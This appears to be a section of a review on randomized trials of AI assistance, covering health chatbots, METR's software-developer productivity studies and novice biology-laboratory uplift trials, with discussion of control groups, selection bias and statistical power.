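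Participants also never saw the worst advice, because a second AI model screened every reply and GPT-4o rewrote any that it flagged as harmful. The researchers checked the flagged replies by hand and judged 0.09% of all the chatbot's messages potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 people (about 1%) would have received at least one of these messages. The low rate is reassuring about ordinary questions, but the trial cannot show whether people would have followed harmful advice.

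The advice did not improve well-being, measured by a combined score from ten questionnaires. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the control arm, who had talked about hobbies (interval 0.03 to 0.15 lower). At the follow-up they scored 0.02 lower (interval 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher). If the score has a standard deviation of about 1, as such scores usually do, the follow-up result rules out all but a very small benefit.

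People who said they had followed the advice improved more than those who had not, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. Acting on any suggestion may improve people's mood, or people whose lives are already improving may find it easier to act. The same selection problem affected the comparison of patients whom British GPs chose to examine with the AI stethoscope.

One short conversation may be too little. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a trial of Flourish, an app designed to support students' well-being and encourage them to connect with other people. The app improved students' well-being, mainly by strengthening positive emotions.

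### What people say they did

The 75.6% figure comes from participants' own reports. "Following advice" could mean taking one walk or leaving a job, and some people may have said yes because they thought the researchers wanted that answer. Others would have done the same thing without the chatbot, just as doctors treating kidney injury did some of what the experts advised without having seen the advice.

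The control arm does not solve this problem, because it received different advice. Trying a new recipe is easier than confronting a manager, so the 16-point gap reflects both how much the advice influenced people and how easy it was to follow. Researchers could have the chatbot write advice for everyone based on an initial questionnaire, show it to a random half, and later ask both halves whether they had done what their advice recommended. Bank statements, appointment records or step counts could confirm some of the answers.

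According to the review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, experiments on whether people follow chatbots' health advice have mostly measured what people intend to do rather than what they do.

### Real decisions at a Chinese hospital

The strongest 2026 trial, *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), avoids much of this difficulty by using hospital records. It took place at a large public hospital in Sichuan province, where patients booked appointments online in June 2025. For 117 of the doctors, the hospital sent patients in a random half of the appointments a link to a medical chatbot about a day before the visit. The doctors did not know about the experiment.

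Over 11,666 visits, patients with the link were 4.6 percentage points less likely to receive a prescription (the average was 87%) and 2.7 points more likely to have a diagnostic test (the average was 23%). Both changes match what the chatbot told patients. It attached a warning to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers' fear of being sued, which is a risk with a harmful drug but usually not with an unnecessary test. When they sent the same opening messages to six other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all six favoured tests over drugs, so the pattern is not confined to old models.

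Patients used the chatbot before only 17% of the visits for which they had a link. Dividing the effects by that share, as in the stethoscope example, gives a 27-point fall in prescriptions and a 16-point rise in tests among users. These effects are surprisingly large, given that at least three-quarters of the recorded conversations consisted of a single message and a reply. The fall in prescriptions is about seven times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the invitation may have influenced patients who ignored the chatbot, so the intention-to-treat results are more trustworthy.

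The trial's survey answers and records also disagreed. Of the patients with a link who answered a survey, 84.5% said they intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with about 90% of respondents without one. But according to the records, both groups bought their drugs and completed their tests at similar rates. Patients may have exaggerated their doubts, or the few who answered may have been unusual. Only 11% of patients with a link responded, compared with about 14% of those without one.

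The hospital's patients were mostly rural and had little experience with AI, so the effect may be smaller where people already ask a chatbot before seeing a doctor.

### Choosing a control conversation

Luettgau and colleagues chose the hobby conversation to separate the effect of discussing a problem from the pleasure of chatting. The comparison does this well, but it cannot show whether either conversation was better than none. Well-being returned to roughly its starting level in both groups, which might have happened without any chatbot. Adding a group that answered the questionnaires but had no conversation would have resolved this.

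Two Google trials from 2026 compared chatbots only with other chatbots. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), people used chatbots to prepare for real medical appointments. After using a chatbot that guided them through the preparation, 73.8% felt prepared, compared with 57.0% after using the same model with minimal instructions. In the second trial, 992 people discussed relationships with an AI on five consecutive days. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the changes in how they saw the AI, such as feeling closer to it, to repeated use rather than personalization. But every participant used an AI, so answering similar questions daily could also have contributed.

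| Trial | What the control group had | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | Their usual sources, mostly online | A chatbot instead of a web search |
| Luettgau and colleagues | A chat about hobbies | Discussing a problem instead of a hobby |
| Tan and colleagues | The same model with minimal instructions | Better instructions |
| Akbulut and colleagues | An AI without personal information | Personalization |
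| Li and colleagues | The same chatbot without lessons | The lessons |
| Chen and colleagues | No link to the chatbot | Offering a chatbot before a visit |

The fairest control for deciding whether the public should use chatbots for advice is whatever people would otherwise do, which may be searching the web, talking to a friend or doing nothing. A developer choosing between two versions of a chatbot only needs to compare them with each other.

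### When following advice helps or harms

Following advice can help or harm a patient. In Sichuan, fewer prescriptions would help patients who did not need the drugs, and Chinese hospitals are known to overprescribe. But a patient with pneumonia who goes without antibiotics could die. Patients with the link were slightly less likely to return within two weeks, which could mean they recovered or gave up on the hospital. Chen and colleagues do not claim that patients were better off.

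The result is easier to interpret when the recommended action has a known benefit. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* reports a trial in China that randomized 180 school classes, with 2,671 parents. After two weeks, 7.1% of parents with the chatbot had vaccinated their daughters or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of the others. Since the vaccine prevents cancer, this is good evidence of a benefit, although a simple reminder might have produced some of the increase. For more varied advice, independent experts could rate each suggestion without knowing whether the person followed it. The researchers could then count how often people followed the good advice and the bad.

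### Harm that is rare or late

Because an average can hide harm to a few people, Luettgau and colleagues also counted participants whose symptoms of depression or anxiety became clearly worse. About 6 to 8% did in every arm. But the control arm had only about 230 people, so the margin of error for the difference between arms is roughly 3.5 percentage points, and the trial could have missed an increase from 7% to 10%.

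Much rarer harms could go undetected. If each person has a probability p of serious harm, the chance that nobody among n people suffers it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. If 2,000 people receive advice in a trial and none suffers serious harm, the result is therefore still compatible with a rate of 0.15%. Chen and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure that 230 million people discuss their health with ChatGPT each week, and 0.15% of them would be about 345,000 people.

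Late harm is difficult to measure because people stop answering surveys. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and only 439 of them (37%) responded again about a year later. Tan and colleagues randomized 5,960 people, of whom 802 had a conversation that counted in the analysis, and received reports on only 95 conversations two weeks later. Even losing 5% of participants, as Luettgau and colleagues did, could hide rare harm. If a conversation seriously harms one person in 1,000, 50 times as many people drop out as are harmed, and those harmed may be the least likely to come back.

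Researchers can use medical records to follow nearly everyone at little cost. Chen and colleagues checked the records again three to six months after the visits. Patients who had received the link were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to have a test when they came in, though this result was only marginally significant. The difference in prescriptions had disappeared.

Low use remains a problem because it makes rare harms harder to detect. If everyone assigned to the chatbot uses it, a trial needs about 47,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a serious harm from 1 to 2 per 1,000 people. If only 17% use it, as in Sichuan, the trial needs more than a million. A developer could avoid most of this problem by randomizing people when they ask for advice. One group would get the usual chatbot, and the other would get a version that asks more questions or refers people to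 a professional sooner. With participants' consent, researchers could then check hospital and death records for a year or more, while an independent safety board watched for early signs of harm.

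## Software developers with and without AI: when the control group disappears

Most of the patients in Sichuan who received a chatbot link ignored it. Software developers pose the opposite problem. Many now refuse to work without AI, but a trial needs some work done without it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem between its first and second trials of AI coding tools.

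### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip for each task then determined whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

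The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it. The tasks averaged about two hours each and took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2 to 39%).

Much of the AI's output was not good enough for these projects. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and all of them said they had to modify the code it wrote. In the labelled screen recordings, developers spent about 9% of their time on AI tasks reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and another 4% waiting for it. The slowdown also seemed larger on tasks they already knew how to do. A newcomer to the same code might well have been faster with AI.

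The evidence that AI slowed these developers down is fairly weak, since an interval about 12% wider would include zero effect. The evidence against a large speedup is much stronger, because the 24% time saving the developers had expected is far outside the interval.

### What randomizing tasks gains and assumes

Becker and colleagues randomized tasks rather than people, so each developer worked in both conditions. A fast programmer therefore lowers both average task times equally, without changing the difference between them.

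Suppose each developer does m tasks and the intracluster correlation is ρ. Randomizing by developer multiplies the number of tasks a trial needs by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, while randomizing tasks within each developer multiplies it by 1 − ρ. With 15 tasks per developer and ρ = 0.2, the factors are 3.8 and 0.8, so randomizing by developer would take nearly five times as many tasks.

The forecasts made the estimate more precise too. The researchers used the model

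log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + error,

where T is the time a task took, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1, so a slowdown of 19% corresponds to β = 0.17. By chance, the tasks with AI allowed had somewhat longer forecasts. The raw averages differ by 34%, and adjusting for the forecasts reduces this to 19%. The adjustment is safe because developers made their forecasts before the coin flip. It also absorbed most of the differences between developers, so the gain from randomizing tasks was probably smaller here than in the example.

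The design assumes that one task does not affect another, but a developer who learns something about the code from an AI on Monday may finish Tuesday's task faster without it. Developers also chose the order of their tasks after the coin flips. If they did the tasks without AI when they were fresh and left the others for the evening, AI would look slower than it is. No developer reported doing this, but the researchers could not rule it out.

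Rule-breaking probably doesn't explain the result. The recordings showed developers using AI in 3 of 54 tasks where it was forbidden, and not using it in 16% of those where it was allowed. Both would shrink the measured effect without reversing it. Developers may also have done more on each task when they had AI, since they wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast task time. But that difference could be chance (p = 0.16), and longer code isn't necessarily better.

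### What developers believed

| | Change in time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

After months of using the tools, the developers were still wrong by about 40 percentage points about how AI affected their speed. They were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take long, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. But a developer does each task only once, with or without AI, and never finds out how long it would have taken the other way.

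The mistaken belief may have caused part of the slowdown. The developers did not have to use AI, so anyone who noticed it slowing them down could have stopped. Some may have accepted slower work because it was easier. One said tasks with AI felt like less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. Work that takes less effort may also seem to take less time, though the trial did not test this.

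### The second trial

METR began a new trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, to see whether better tools had changed the result. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) estimates that with AI allowed, these returning developers took 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that developers had come to find the control condition, working without AI, unattractive.

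Neither result is clear evidence of a speedup, but there is stronger evidence of a change since the first trial. Assuming the two estimates are independent, the p-value for the difference between 19% more time and 18% less is about 0.02. But the first estimate covers all 16 original developers, while the second covers only the ten who came back, who may have been unusual.

METR considers the results unreliable, mainly because certain developers and tasks were missing from the trial. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30 to 50% said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

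METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to put up with working without AI. Based on interviews and surveys, METR thinks developers' higher expectations of AI mattered more than the pay cut. That is plausible, but the pay and the tools changed together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. METR could have offered a random half of the developers the old rate and compared how many joined and which tasks they submitted.

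This selection happened before randomization, so the comparison was still fair for the tasks developers submitted, but those tasks no longer represented their work. An intention-to-treat analysis cannot correct this, because it protects only against bias from what people do after randomization. Researchers in the AI stethoscope trial could count diagnoses among all registered patients, but METR has no record of how long the withheld tasks took.

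Some developers also left tasks unfinished after learning that they could not use AI, and one finished none of them. This damages the randomized comparison. If the abandoned tasks were the longest ones, the remaining tasks without AI would be easier than those with AI, and AI would look less useful than it was. In the first trial, developers had left almost as many tasks unfinished with AI (six) as without it (seven).

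Agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision, made it hard to measure how long even finished tasks took. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes giving an agent instructions, works on something else for 50 minutes, and then checks the result for 10 minutes. The task took 20 minutes of attention but 70 minutes from start to finish. If some developers report the first figure and others the second, their average has no clear meaning.

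### How withheld tasks hide a speedup

Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer has ten tasks to do.

| Kind of task | Number | Hours each without AI | Hours each with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fixes in familiar code | 5 | 2 | 2.2 |
| New features | 3 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Long, repetitive rewrites | 2 | 10 | 4 |

All ten tasks would take 42 hours without AI and 29.8 hours with it, a saving of 29%. But the developer dreads doing a ten-hour rewrite by hand and submits only the other eight tasks. Those would take 22 hours without AI and 21.8 with it, so the trial would find a saving of 1%. (METR's model gives every task equal weight however long it is. It would find a saving of 15% for all ten tasks and a slowdown of 2% for the eight.)

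Better AI can make the trial's result worse. Suppose a year later a new feature takes 1.5 hours with AI, and the other times stay the same. The true time saving rises to 44%. If the developer now also refuses to write new features by hand, only the small fixes remain in the trial, and it would show that AI makes work 10% slower.

For this reason, METR regards its estimates as a likely lower bound on how much AI helped. This is probably right for the time saved, although the miscounted hours could bias the estimates in either direction. But the estimates may overstate how much AI added to the value of the work, because some developers said that agents had changed which tasks they attempted, and saving many hours on an unimportant task adds little value.

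TFD, an outside analyst, looked for signs of this selection in the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026). The estimated speedup was 6% for the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that AI would have helped with the missing half about as much as it did in the most favourable cases in the data, which raised the overall estimate to 20%.

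One would expect the difference between 12% and 5% if developers withheld the tasks best suited to AI, but TFD gives no confidence intervals and chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a large gap. The 20% is also not an upper limit. If AI shortens a task from 20 hours to 2, it saves 90% of the time, far more than in any group of tasks that TFD could observe. METR could have learned more by asking developers to log every task before the draw, including the ones they held back, with a forecast for each.

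### Other ways to measure the effect

METR listed six alternatives, each with a weakness. The simplest is a short, intensive trial with higher pay, so that developers submit and finish all their tasks. But the cost rises as AI improves. At $150 an hour, a task that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without it costs $300 in one condition and $3,000 in the other. A short trial also cannot show whether people get better at using the tools over several months.

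Randomizing whole developers, so that each uses AI for everything or for nothing, would stop them from choosing tasks according to the condition they might get. It would also prevent learning from carrying over between tasks. But METR expects that even more developers would refuse to join, and those who joined might quit if assigned to work without AI. The trial would also need about 1.7 times as many tasks to get an equally precise estimate, assuming 14 tasks per developer, as in the second trial, and a ρ of 0.05 after adjusting for forecasts.

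A survey by METR (2026) gives a rough idea of what such a trial would have to pay. In early 2026, it asked 349 technical workers about their AI tools, and the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep the tools for that month. Half would therefore want more than that to go without them, and the heaviest users, whose work matters most for the question, would probably want the most. Answers to hypothetical questions are unreliable, and METR suggests that any future survey actually take away some respondents' access for a month.

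Surveys are cheaper than trials, but the first trial showed how wrong people can be about their own speed. The median respondent in the 2026 survey reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median reported increase in the value of respondents' work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 result. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed especially large gains in value. It could see public work from only two, and concluded that both had exaggerated. The sample may also be unusual, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed answered the survey.

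Records of ordinary work avoid refusals and faulty memories. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events at 718 companies that adopted AI at different times. After companies adopted coding agents, their developers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. The number of finished tasks did not clearly rise, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer and more changes needed revision, so checking the code had become the bottleneck.

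This design resembles a stepped-wedge trial, except that nobody randomized the adoption dates. Chen and Stratton must assume that, without AI, early adopters would have followed the same trends as late adopters and companies that never adopted. They argue that the dates depended largely on slow legal and security checks, but a company that was about to grow might have hurried to buy AI. Their study also measures the effect of a company adopting AI, which is smaller than the effect on a developer who uses it every day.

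Counting code within one company requires even stronger assumptions. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, uses a standard economic model in which a researcher's output rises by a factor of

U = M^β,

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of working time that went into coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, output rises 2.8 times. But AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as much code with AI allowed, and correcting for that lowers the answer to about 2.1. The model also assumes that people divide their time sensibly, which is doubtful given that the developers in the first trial kept using tools that slowed them down. Kwa's best guess is about 2.5, and others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the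 conclusion.

METR can also test agents without recruiting developers, but such tests, like offline accuracy tests in medicine, leave out the people who have to use the result. According to METR's research notes, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in one popular benchmark.

The remaining alternative is to give everyone the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a program that trains AI models. METR randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8x speedup.

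This design solves the recruitment problem, because nobody has to work without AI, and participants cannot withhold tasks. But it measures only how much better one model is than another. The ratio could be the same whether both models helped enormously or both slowed people down. The result also comes from a single task scored by running time, which is easy to measure, and AI tends to do best on such tasks. A larger version could use a dozen tasks drawn at random from a team's backlog, including some that require judgment about what to build.

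### Coding agents in late 2026

The tools in METR's first trial are now far out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures progress by the length of task that a model completes half of the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed this length doubling every four months, and the November 2026 update found some abilities still improving exponentially. At that rate, the length would increase 32-fold in the 20 months after March 2025, when the first trial was under way. The slowdown measured in that trial is therefore very weak evidence about what experienced developers would gain from AI today.

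Agents are still less reliable on real work than this suggests. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI figures showing that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and failed 75% of the time at writing the complex code that runs the company's models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Judgment also remains a weakness. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none useful, according to Newsroom America.

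The size of the speedup matters most at the companies that build AI, where nobody seems likely to join a control group. METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks without one. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmarks and the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning. Anthropic could produce better evidence without taking AI away from anyone by giving each new model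 to a random half of its research teams a few weeks before the rest.

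## Novices in a biology laboratory: a trial of misuse risk

Beginners are more willing to join a control group than programmers who depend on AI, because they have no faster way of working to give up. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 beginners around Boston to test whether AI models help untrained people acquire laboratory skills that could be misused. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, 77 of them, chosen at random, worked with the internet and the leading mid-2025 language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen dangerous questions.

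The participants attempted five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks unconnected, so nobody could make anything dangerous. Three tasks formed the core sequence: cell culture (keeping human cells alive over several generations), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and the production of a harmless virus. Participants received a goal for each task and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions or teacher.

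Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, the trial's main outcome, as did five of the 76 without models (6.6%). The models seemed more useful for parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059), and people with models got further through the intermediate steps of every task. Readers can therefore cite the trial as evidence that AI does not help novices or that it helps them modestly, depending on how much weight they give to a main outcome with nine successes in total.

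### Keeping the two arms apart

Participants worked on laptops and phones supplied by the researchers. For the internet arm, firewalls blocked all known language models, including the AI summaries that appear above search results. Everyone could read discussion forums but not post on them, and the researchers blocked email and messaging so that nobody could get help from a person. The two arms worked in separate rooms.

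In an exit survey, four people in the internet arm admitted using AI for the study, in at most a quarter of sessions. Excluding them changed none of the conclusions. Others may have used AI without reporting it, since participants had their own devices at home, but a few more such users would have diluted the measured effect only slightly.

The assessors did not know which participants had used AI. Participants labelled their samples with a secret code, and two couriers with no part in the assessment collected the samples and shuffled those from different arms together. An independent statistician ran the random draw with numbers from a public source, at times announced in advance, so nobody could repeat the draw until they liked the result. The researchers registered the main outcome before the trial and a detailed analysis plan before they learned who was in which arm.

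Dropout was low and about equal in both arms. Thirteen people with access to models and 12 without it stopped early or missed too many sessions. The main analysis counted them as failures unless they had already succeeded. In METR's study, by contrast, developers abandoned tasks when they learned that they could not use AI.

### What changed during the trial

The researchers gave the AI arm access to OpenAI's new GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended, and to Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it ended. People get new models this way in ordinary life, but the result therefore reflects a mixture of models, mostly older ones.

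The researchers also lowered some of the thresholds for success. When few participants passed the warm-up task, they let people who came close move on, and after ten days they let everyone move on. After the trial, they cut the quantity required for success in virus production to a fifth of the original, because the supplies they had provided made the first target unrealistic. They still did not know who was in which arm, so they could not have picked a threshold to favour one, but the change made success in that task easier than originally planned.

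The results for individual tasks are harder to interpret, because participants had to complete cell culture before they could attempt virus production. Fourteen people with models and nine without them succeeded at virus production, a ratio of 1.5. But 53 people with models had completed cell culture, compared with 42 without. Among those who had completed it, 26% succeeded at virus production with models and 21% without, a ratio of 1.2. Part of the apparent benefit in the later task therefore came from the earlier one. But the second comparison is no longer randomized, because people who needed a model's help to complete cell culture may have been less skilled than those who completed it without a model.

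### Why the trial could not detect a doubling

Hong and colleagues based the size of the trial on pilot simulations that proved far too optimistic about two of the three core tasks. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| | Without models: assumed | Without models: actual | With models: assumed | With models: actual |
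|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

With the assumed success rates, 75 people per arm would have given a 90% chance of a significant result. With the internet arm's actual success rate, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Doubling the odds would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise with the same one-sided test, a trial would need roughly 630 people in total.

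Five people without models finished, so at least 13 of the 77 people with models would have had to finish for the difference to reach significance. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence about whether the models helped. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters, multiplied it by about two and a half, or had any effect in between.

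The trial shows that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists. By the usual formula, the confidence interval around the 5.2% success rate runs from about 2% to 13%, far below the 40% in the plan. This result is useful evidence about how many people could do this work with a model's help, but much weaker evidence about uplift, which is how many more people could do it because of the model.

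Too small a sample is a more serious problem in a misuse trial than in most others, because a developer may treat the failure to detect a danger as a reason to release the model. In contrast, a drug usually stays off the market if its trial is too small to detect a benefit.

### What the forecasters got wrong

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result before it was known. The group included 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

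| Median forecast of completing all three tasks | Without models | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the work best, overestimated the novices most. They may have forgotten how hard the work was to learn, but there were only 17 of them, so the result could also be partly due to chance.

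The trial clearly contradicts the forecast that 27% of novices would succeed with models. It does not contradict the forecast uplift of 2.25 times (27% with models against 12% without), because the trial's interval extends to 2.62. The virologists' medians imply an uplift of only 1.3 times, so they could have been right about how much the models helped but badly wrong about how many people would succeed.

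The result still influenced views on risk. Of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, nine raised it and 30 did not change it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters what their estimate would be if a future trial found success rates of 25% with models and 5% without. The median was then 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would roughly double their original estimate of the risk. Even people who take such trials seriously evidently think an outbreak depends on more than laboratory skill.

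### Combining the five tasks

Because so few people finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks. In outline, their preferred model is

log-odds of success = αⱼ + uᵢ + (β + bⱼ) × AI,

where αⱼ reflects how easy task j is, uᵢ is the skill of participant i, and AI is 1 for people with models and 0 for the rest. The average effect of the models is β, and bⱼ allows the effect to differ between tasks. The analysis assumes that the five effects resemble one another, so it pulls each one towards the average, most strongly where a task has few successes.

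For the core sequence, the estimated gain with AI models is 1.32-fold, with a 95% credible interval of 0.69 to 2.35, meaning there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range if the statistical model is right. For a typical task of this kind, including ones the trial did not test, the estimated gain is 1.42-fold (0.74 to 2.62).

The raw ratio of 0.79 becomes 1.32 in the combined analysis because of the results on individual tasks. More people succeeded at virus production in the AI arm than in the internet arm (14 versus 9), and slightly fewer succeeded at cloning (12 versus 14). Multiplying the ratios of those two success rates gives about 1.3, the ratio one would expect for the whole sequence if success at one task were unrelated to success at the other. But only four people with models succeeded at both, compared with five without. Active Site points out that with so few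 successes, one or two lucky participants can swing the main result. The combined analysis depends much less on those few people.

This analysis calls for caution because the researchers chose it after the trial, and nobody can know what they would have tried if the main result had been positive. They compared four versions of the statistical model, though, and found similar combined estimates. A bigger weakness is that the analysis assumes the AI's effects are similar across tasks. How much it helps with pipetting, the warm-up task, is weak evidence of how much it helps with assembling DNA, and five tasks are a small sample for estimating the effect on a typical one. The estimate of 1.32 is probably the best available guess for mid-2025 models, but even if the analysis is right, there is about a 22% chance that they gave no help or did harm. A trial would need about 3,900 people to confirm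 an effect of that size on the core sequence.

People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. That count overstates the evidence that the models helped, because someone who gets stuck at the third step of a task also counts as missing all the later ones. A separate analysis of how far each person got in each task estimated an 81% to 96% probability that the models helped, depending on the task.

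The cell culture result looks stronger among the 128 people who attended nearly every session: 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without (p = 0.025). This per-protocol comparison is less suspect than the one in the AI stethoscope trial because attendance was almost equal in the two arms. But the researchers tested four tasks separately, and if the models were useless, four independent tests would still produce at least one p-value that low about 10% of the time.

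### Large gains on a screen

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month, found a much larger effect. In this study, 57 novices worked on difficult biology questions and programming tasks on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Their accuracy was about 5% without models and over 17% with them. The headline figure of 4.16 (interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio; accuracy itself was about 3.5 times as high with models.

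Experts without AI had attempted four of the study's eight sets of tasks, and novices with models beat them on three of those four. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time.

The design was weaker than that of the laboratory trial. In six of the eight question sets, only ten people answered, and they alternated between working with and without models in a fixed order, not a random one. They could also have used something they learned from a model in a later task without one, which would make the measured gain too small. These flaws probably don't explain a difference this large.

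The exception was a long virology task, on which people scored 0.58 without models and 0.53 with them. Everyone doing that task had received the published paper it was based on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this removed the need to search for information. If so, much of the models' help on other tasks came from finding information.

Models alone often did better than novices using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, models alone scored 0.49, while novices with models scored 0.25. Bean and colleagues also found that chatbots alone did better than members of the public who asked them about medical scenarios.

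*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller trial, also in a real laboratory. The trial randomly assigned ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory to two groups of five, one with ChatGPT and one without. On the first attempt, three people in the ChatGPT group completed a routine procedure, compared with one in the control group. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which would tend to hide any benefit. After a second attempt, four people in the ChatGPT group had succeeded. The article gives the control group's total as three, but its own counts add up to two.

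Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should record in detail where people succeed and fail, rather than aim for statistical significance. These records can reveal problems that a success rate doesn't show. In early tests, for example, a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. But ten detailed case histories cannot show whether a model doubles the number of people who succeed, which matters for decisions about releasing it. Romero-Severson and colleagues also advise letting everyone attempt every stage, even after failing an earlier one. This would have helped Hong and colleagues separate the effects on individual tasks.

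### Why good answers did not become laboratory success

The usual explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, know-how people pick up through practice and find hard to put into words. Participants in both arms rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, which fits this explanation, since a video can show a careful hand movement. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on both February studies, concludes that the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. It adds that the physical barriers would matter less to a novice who could have trained staff or an automated laboratory do the work.

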